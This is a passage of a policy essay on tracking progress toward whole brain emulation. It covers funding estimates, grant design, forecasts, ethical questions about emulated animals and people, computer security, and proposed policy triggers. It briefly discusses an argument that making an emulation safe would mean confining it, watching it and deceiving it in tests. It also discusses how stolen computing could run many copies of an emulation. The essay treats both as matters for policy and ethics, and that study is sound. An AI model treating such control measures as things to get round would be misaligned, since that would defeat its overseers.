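| People working directly on emulation | Fewer than 500 | An informal estimate |
| People including overlapping fields | Probably fewer than 5,000 | Depends on which fields count |
| Spending on emulation | Low tens of millions of dollars a year | One author's estimate |
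| Spending on basic neuroscience worldwide | $0.5 billion or $0.8 billion a year | Two figures from the same project |
| NIH neuroscience funding | More than doubled from 2008 to 2024 | Cuts since then |

The first and third rows do not fit together well. Dividing $30 million a year among 500 people gives $60,000 each, which would hardly cover salaries, let alone microscopes. At $150,000 per person, the same budget would pay for 200 people. Zanichelli and colleagues also write that everyone focused on emulation could fit in "a single workshop room", which suggests a number well below 500. A named list of groups, with staff numbers and a stated rule for inclusion, would be more useful than any of these estimates.

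The figures for basic neuroscience also conflict. Zanichelli and colleagues give $0.5 billion a year over 20 years, or $10 billion in total. Schons gives $8 billion for the past ten years, which would leave only $2 billion for the ten before. Spending would have to have quadrupled from one decade to the next, so the figures are probably based on different definitions.

Government funding has become less certain. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that US agencies have cancelled neuroscience grants and awarded fewer new ones. The 33 neuroscientists it surveyed received about 60% of their funding from governments, and the NIH mouse-mapping programme also depends on government money. A tracker should therefore record the money paid out each year as well as the amount announced.

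### What the 2023 workshop supported

The Foresight Institute held its workshop partly because some participants hoped that faster progress on emulation could make AI safer by providing human-like software minds before other advanced AI arrived. The thirty participants voted on projects, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

The winner was a survey comparing methods of scanning brains by resolution, speed and cost, to help funders choose which to develop. Its proposers expected it to take four to six months and cost $5,000 to $50,000. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, which appeared the following year, makes much the same comparison and recommends pursuing several methods at once. Such a survey was a sensible thing to fund first because cost estimates differed so widely. Robert McIntyre, one of the speakers, thought a project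 could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million, while Schons's estimate for the first human connectome is about a thousand times higher.

The third-placed project, on brain-computer interfaces for AI safety, proposed a rule for dividing money among untested ideas. The rule, called upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each idea's average result so far, and the bonus is larger for ideas with fewer trials. In a common version,

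score = average result + √(2 ln N ÷ n),

where N is the total number of trials and n is the number for that idea. If idea A has averaged 0.6 in eight trials and idea B 0.5 in two, their scores are 1.36 and 2.02, so the next grant goes to B. This suits experiments that cost less than $1 million and take a few months. It is little help with a billion-dollar mouse project that a funder can try only once.

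*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is much less hopeful about the safety benefits. It roughly estimates that emulation research would reduce existential risk by 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars, or about three in a million for a $100 million grant. It judges that such a grant would probably not be cost-effective before advanced AI arrives. Someone funding neuroscience or medicine could accept that estimate and still support the same project.

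### When a target distorts the work

Researchers will pursue whatever funders reward. Because mouse neurons take much longer to proofread than fly neurons, a grant that paid per neuron would pay about 80 times as much per hour for work on flies. Even within one mouse brain, it would encourage teams to finish small local neurons and leave the long ones that connect distant regions. Paying for each synapse that joins two finished neurons would reduce this problem.

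Publicity can have a similar effect. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the nonprofit Carboncopies, warns of "Science by Press Release". Eon Systems' website prominently displays its fly model's 139,255 neurons and 50 million connections, and says that the fly has "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." These claims are hard to reconcile with the company's technical post, which describes hand-chosen links and trained walking controllers. The website also gives 91% as the model's accuracy in matching neural responses, whereas the company's chief executive gave the same figure for behaviour.

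Sandberg and Bostrom wanted researchers to validate every step so that bad data or methods would not mislead later work. Funders can encourage this by paying in stages. They might release $6 million of a $10 million grant when a team delivers data that meet agreed quality standards, and the other $4 million after an independent group has tested the team's model on data the team has not seen. The team should receive most of the second payment even if the model fails, provided it publishes the result. Otherwise it would have a reason to choose an easy test or hide a failure.

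## Using the indicators in ethics and public policy

A government can use a forecast of human brain emulation to decide when to start preparing. That decision depends on the early end of the forecast range, not the median arrival date. If laws and computer systems would take 20 years to adapt, and ministers will accept a 10% chance of being unready, preparation should begin 20 years before the date by which emulation is 10% likely. In Sandberg's model, counting the 20% of scenarios in which emulation never succeeds, that date is about 2046, so preparation should begin now. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey put that date at 2075, which would allow a start in 2055.

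For a plan that runs to 2056, Sandberg's model gives roughly a 25% chance that emulation will arrive in time to affect it, and the survey gives less than 10%. Both figures are too large to ignore, but they differ enough that it makes sense to start with inexpensive preparations. The chance could also rise quickly, since the model puts it at 2% by 2040 and 40% by 2064, a period that fits within one civil servant's career.

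### How much warning to expect

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, researchers will be emulating small animals while they wait for cheaper computers. The earlier price trend, a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years, gives a rough estimate of that wait. If computing needs grow in proportion to the number of neurons, a budget just large enough to emulate a fly would be enough for a mouse about 18 years later and for a human about 20 years after that. A project willing to spend a hundred times as much on the human as on the mouse would cut the second wait to seven years.

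If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, a single discovery might make it possible to emulate a mouse and a human within a few years of each other. Sandberg warns that by then, after a long quiet period, society may no longer think the field is worth monitoring.

A flat indicator is therefore much weaker evidence of safety in one case than in the other. For example, a forecaster might give emulation a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, then see a decade pass without any animal emulation. The likelihoods below are invented.

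| Bottleneck | Chance of a quiet decade if emulation is coming | Chance if it is not | Forecast after the quiet decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Neuroscience | 90% | 95% | 19% |

The second row is more relevant now, because modellers of small brains lack data rather than computers. Years of little visible progress could also make the arrival of whole brain emulation more abrupt by increasing the overshoot.

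If scanning comes last and most emulations are copies of a few people, who those people are will matter a great deal. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the concern that people with dangerous personality traits could gain power through emulation. Screening would be practical for ten donors but not for ten million.

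### Which questions become practical at which milestone

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral problems that emulation would raise. The publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), lists several, including whether emulations can suffer, when it is acceptable to end or revive one, and what happens if someone deletes one copy and leaves others running. These questions will not all become urgent at the same time. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* reports that Sandberg expects the first attempts to use animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by mice.

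| Milestone | Question that becomes practical | What indicators can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Snail or fly emulation | Can it replace experiments on living animals? | Prediction scores in untried conditions |
| Mouse emulation | May researchers hurt it or delete it? | Whether its pain pathways respond as a mouse's do |
| Early attempts at a human emulation | What do developers owe to versions that fail? | Number of versions and how long each ran |
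| Working human emulation | Who may switch it off, and who owns its computer? | Running cost; whether it remains stable |
| Several copies of one person | Which copy must keep a promise the original made? | How far the copies have diverged |

The question about failed versions is the easiest to overlook. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, a fictional emulation whose makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then correct the result by trial and error. Emma takes the equivalent of several million years of brain activity to reach a state resembling dreaming or psychosis, and another million or so to think coherently. She may well have experiences in the dreamlike stage, but her fidelity score would be low throughout, and a tracker that counted only successful emulations would record nothing. Developers should therefore log the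 simulated hours of failed versions too.

According to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, the first conscious machines might have severe deficits and experience them, but no one would represent these machines on any ethics committee.

Bradley and Saad's main argument is that developers trying to make a human emulation safe would probably confine it, watch it, deceive it in tests and alter its goals, all of which would be serious wrongs if done to a person. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until these problems are resolved, though they do not claim that an ethical approach is impossible.

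A human emulation could also become ill. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not end the life of a biological person in some condition, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. Society could end up with many emulated "patients". At the $7,620 an hour that Metaculus forecasters expected for the first human emulation, running one patient would cost about $67 million a year. Pausing the emulation and storing the file would be far cheaper, but there is little guidance in medical ethics on whether an indefinite pause harms a patient, because doctors have never had that option.

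### The principle of analogy

Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals. Under this principle, as BioEdge quotes it, researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. If an experiment on a real mouse would require an anaesthetic, the emulated mouse should receive a simulated anaesthetic.

His reason was caution. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it. The precaution matters more for software than for animals because software is easy to rerun. Even if there is only a 1% chance that an emulated mouse feels pain, a million runs of a painful experiment amount to 10,000 suffering mice on average.

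Sandberg also suggests leaving pain systems out of the model. This would work for some research, but the result would no longer be a whole brain emulation. It would also behave wrongly wherever pain affects what an animal does or learns, which would lower its fidelity score.

Some philosophers dispute that emulations could feel anything. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarises Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular material, for example on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If Mandelbaum is right, an emulation that reproduced only the brain's causal structure would feel nothing, and the principle would obstruct research without protecting anyone. But the principle applies as long as there is a reasonable chance that he is wrong. Unless he could show that this chance is negligible, his objection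 would justify giving emulations weaker protection than animals, in proportion to that chance.

In the forum thread *Ethics of brain emulation*, a commenter on an early draft objected that Sandberg discussed the suffering of software without defining suffering. The principle of treating an emulated animal like the real one can partly avoid this problem, because it applies whatever standard already covers the real animal, but any faults in that standard then carry over. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. Under that act, treating an emulated mouse like a real one would mean giving it no protection. A regulator who adopted the principle would have to say whether emulated mice should be treated as the law treats real mice or as people ought to treat them.

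The analogy also requires an original animal or person whose mental properties the emulation could share, and there may not be one. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, and Emma is an average of thousands. Comparing the emulation with a typical member of the species would usually be good enough for questions about pain. Deletion is harder, because nothing that happens to an animal is comparable to deleting one of two identical copies. A workable rule would have to treat each copy's pain as separate and address deletion without relying on the analogy.

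### Who would enforce it

Chomanski worries more about the power people would have over an emulation than about the pain it might feel. Anyone with access to the computer could erase the emulation, change its mental state or copy it without its knowledge. He thinks creating such a vulnerable being is acceptable only if institutions can prevent its abuse. He doubts that research ethics boards would do so, since there is little solid evidence on how well they protect current human and animal research subjects.

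Sandberg suggested giving human emulations legal ownership of the hardware they run on, along with encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant machines. Encryption would protect emulations from thieves, but an abuser who held the key could use it to block inspectors. Chomanski prefers to rely on competition, with emulations either paying protection agencies from their earnings or choosing which country to be citizens of. The agencies would look after their customers in order to keep them. But an emulation can change agencies only if it can communicate and move, and whoever controls its computer can prevent both. His scheme therefore needs an enforceable right to leave, which requires the public authority he was trying to do without.

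Chomanski accepts that competition would not help animal emulations, because they cannot sign contracts. He suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, even though this would give some of those people a financial interest in finding abuse. Lawsuits would need evidence, so laboratories would have to record which emulations they ran and what they did to them.

### What a fidelity score says about experience and identity

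A perfect emulation would feel nothing if Mandelbaum is right, but otherwise it might feel everything the original did. Its activity and behaviour would be the same in either case, so no fidelity score can help decide whether he is right.

The score matters to someone who thinks the right causal structure might be enough for experience. Suppose a philosopher gives that view a 50% chance. She thinks that if it is true, an excellent emulation is 90% likely to be conscious and a crude one 20% likely, and that if it is false, neither is conscious. Her overall figures are then 45% and 10%. Better fidelity can raise the first figure, but never above 50%. A model stuck in a state like severe pain would match a healthy animal very poorly, so a low score is not evidence that a model is comfortable.

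Two emulations made from one scan would start with identical scores. If personal identity allows at most one of them to be the original person, the scores cannot show which one it is, or whether either is. Tests could show whether particular memories and habits had survived, and a court might well decide that their survival is enough for inheritance or contracts, but that would be a legal decision about which similarities count.

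### Computer security and openness

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the political danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal.

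According to Eckersley's 2015 conversation, a billionaire who manages people badly will struggle to build a large organisation today, but an emulation could use a thousand times more computing to run a thousand copies of itself, all with the same aims. A thief who took over a data centre would therefore gain a loyal workforce at once. Rival groups of emulations that feared this might attack first. Over time, copying could also favour emulations that were aggressive, worked constantly or made as many copies of themselves as possible.

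Whether to publish the technology also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if the computers are secure, and possibly more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They cite some arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software.

Eckersley gave reasons to doubt that premise a year later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015). He said that secure systems will probably require engineers to rebuild hardware from the ground up. Ordinary chips leak information through timing, power use and radio emissions, and computers contain smaller components whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s. He thought that AI developers had little incentive to fix this because they compete to be first. Secure computers may therefore be possible without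 anyone building them, in which case the argument for openness does not yet apply. A tracker could follow the share of large computing clusters whose hardware has passed independent security tests.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. On the price trend above, a given budget would buy a hundredth as much computing if emulation arrived 13 years earlier, but engineers would also have 13 fewer years to rebuild the hardware. If computers stop improving before the neuroscience is ready, which Eckersley thought possible, hurrying would have no benefit.

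Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less strongly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. That presumably makes it harder for one person's copies to dominate. However, governments get the least warning if scanning comes first and understanding last, so following this suggestion would mean accepting less warning in exchange for a greater variety of emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg say that their prediction depends on the scenario.

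*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection to openness. It argues that researchers cannot reach whole brain emulation without first producing partial emulations, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. This would be a strong objection if brain models do help AI developers, which a tracker could test by counting the AI systems that adopt mechanisms from published brain models.

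Carboncopies, by contrast, sees no threat of large-scale violence from emulations. It expects early development to be open, and says that a malicious emulation would be detectable from its power consumption and hardware purchases. Such detection may work for the first emulations if hardware is the bottleneck. The argument is much less convincing if a breakthrough in neuroscience comes late, because in Sandberg's model some emulations would then run on very little power. An emulation using a stolen share of a large data centre would also be hard to detect from the centre's electricity bill.

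Governments can publish some research materials and withhold others. Test methods and animal data carry little of the risk described here, but a scan of a particular person could be stolen and run without consent. That is a reason to keep human scans closed, regardless of who is right about publishing other material.

### An illustrative set of triggers

A trigger commits a government in advance to a particular action if an indicator reaches a set level. The table is the author's own illustration, and its thresholds are starting points for discussion.

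| Trigger | Indicator | Threshold | Action | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated insect emulation | Blind test of what trained flies had learned | 15 of 20 flies correct in each of two independent laboratories; models with shuffled wiring do no better than chance | Require ethics review of animal emulations; commission a study of their legal status | Paperwork for a few laboratories |
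| Mouse connectome | Share of synapses with both ends in proofread neurons, in one mouse | 40%, across 95% of the brain's volume | Set rules on consent and storage for human scans; fund secure hardware | Rules that few people need for decades; some early spending |
| Individual memory retained in a mammal model | The same blind test, with trained mice | 15 of 20 mice correct in each of two independent laboratories | Legislate on ownership, copying and switching off; open international talks | Bad laws that are hard to repeal; research moves abroad |

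The threshold for the connectome is roughly what the male fly map achieved. The memory tests require two laboratories because each team has a 2% chance of passing by guessing, and the chance that at least one team will do so rises with the number of teams. With ten teams, it is 19%. Requiring each pass to be repeated in a second laboratory would lower it to about 0.4%.

Expensive actions need stronger evidence. If C is the cost of acting needlessly and B is the net benefit of acting when the alarm is real, a government should act when the probability that it is real exceeds

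C ÷ (C + B).

Suppose ethics reviews would waste $1 million if the alarm were false and bring $20 million of benefit if it were real. They would be worth starting if the probability that the alarm is real were at least about 5%. New laws that might waste $1 billion if the alarm were false, or bring $3 billion of benefit if it were real, would need a probability of at least 25%.

These triggers work best if researchers emulate small animals first. But a late breakthrough could set off the second and third triggers almost together, or a team might go straight to a human brain. A fourth trigger would help in these cases, set off when a method can predict the activity of individual fish from their brain maps alone. It would show progress on the neuroscience before anyone had applied it to a mammal.

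### Official attention to emulation

Public money already pays for much of the relevant research. Bradley and Saad list Australia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States as supporters of large brain projects. A tracker should record funding for brain research separately from preparation for emulation, because the two are not the same.

The nearest legal precedent for the treatment of emulations may be animal welfare law. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how prepared countries are for artificial sentience, calls the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 the most concrete example of law based on sentience. The act set up an Animal Sentience Committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. Such a committee could reasonably take on the first trigger. However, the act covers only vertebrates, octopuses and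 their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs, so it excludes real fruit flies and would also exclude emulated ones.

The index also cites a survey in which 67 specialists gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are feasible in principle. This is a reason for governments to take the subject seriously, but it is not evidence of when such minds might exist or whether they would be emulations.

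Anyone measuring official attention to emulation should check whether neurotechnology rules, research ethics codes and foresight reports name a responsible body and specify its duties. Counting mentions would be a poor measure, because a foresight report might discuss "mind uploading" at length and recommend nothing. Reviewers should also read documents that don't mention emulation, since a rule on brain data might still cover the scan of a dead donor's brain.

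### Is monitoring premature?

Sceptics who would rather wait before making policy can cite the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom say their workshop avoided ethics and social effects partly because those discussions would benefit from a better understanding of the brain. We still lack that understanding. Forecast dates span more than a century and rest largely on guesses, and rules written now could commit policymakers to definitions that turn out to be wrong. Bradley and Saad accept that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they are feasible at all.

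Sandberg and Bostrom replied to the charge that their study was premature. They argued that when the stakes may be extremely high, people should use the best methods available, even weak ones, because the alternative is "to turn a blind eye". They also asked how anyone could reach a well-grounded view that emulation is far off without first studying the question. Without a limit on cost, the first argument would justify monitoring almost any imagined catastrophe. The second is stronger, because the claim that monitoring is premature is itself a forecast.

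Tracking progress toward emulation would cost little, at $300,000 a year for the two-person team described earlier. If an early warning were worth $1 billion, the team would pay for itself with a 0.03% chance each year of providing one. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation shows only that cost is a weak objection.

In 2014 Sandberg replied differently, arguing that adapting to emulation might take decades of early, worldwide effort. This is more useful to a government because it can check the claim separately for each preparation. Rebuilding the security of computer hardware could easily take 20 years, so it would have to start long before emulation was certain. Requiring ethics review for a handful of laboratories might take one or two years, so it can wait for a result.

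Bradley and Saad add that nobody yet makes money from emulations, so nobody has a financial motive to deny that they could suffer. They also note that cruder brain models and organoids, which are brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory, may raise the same questions sooner. Both points are reasons to decide now how researchers should treat an emulated fly or mouse. Laws on how copies of a person inherit property can wait until a model of a mouse has kept a memory.
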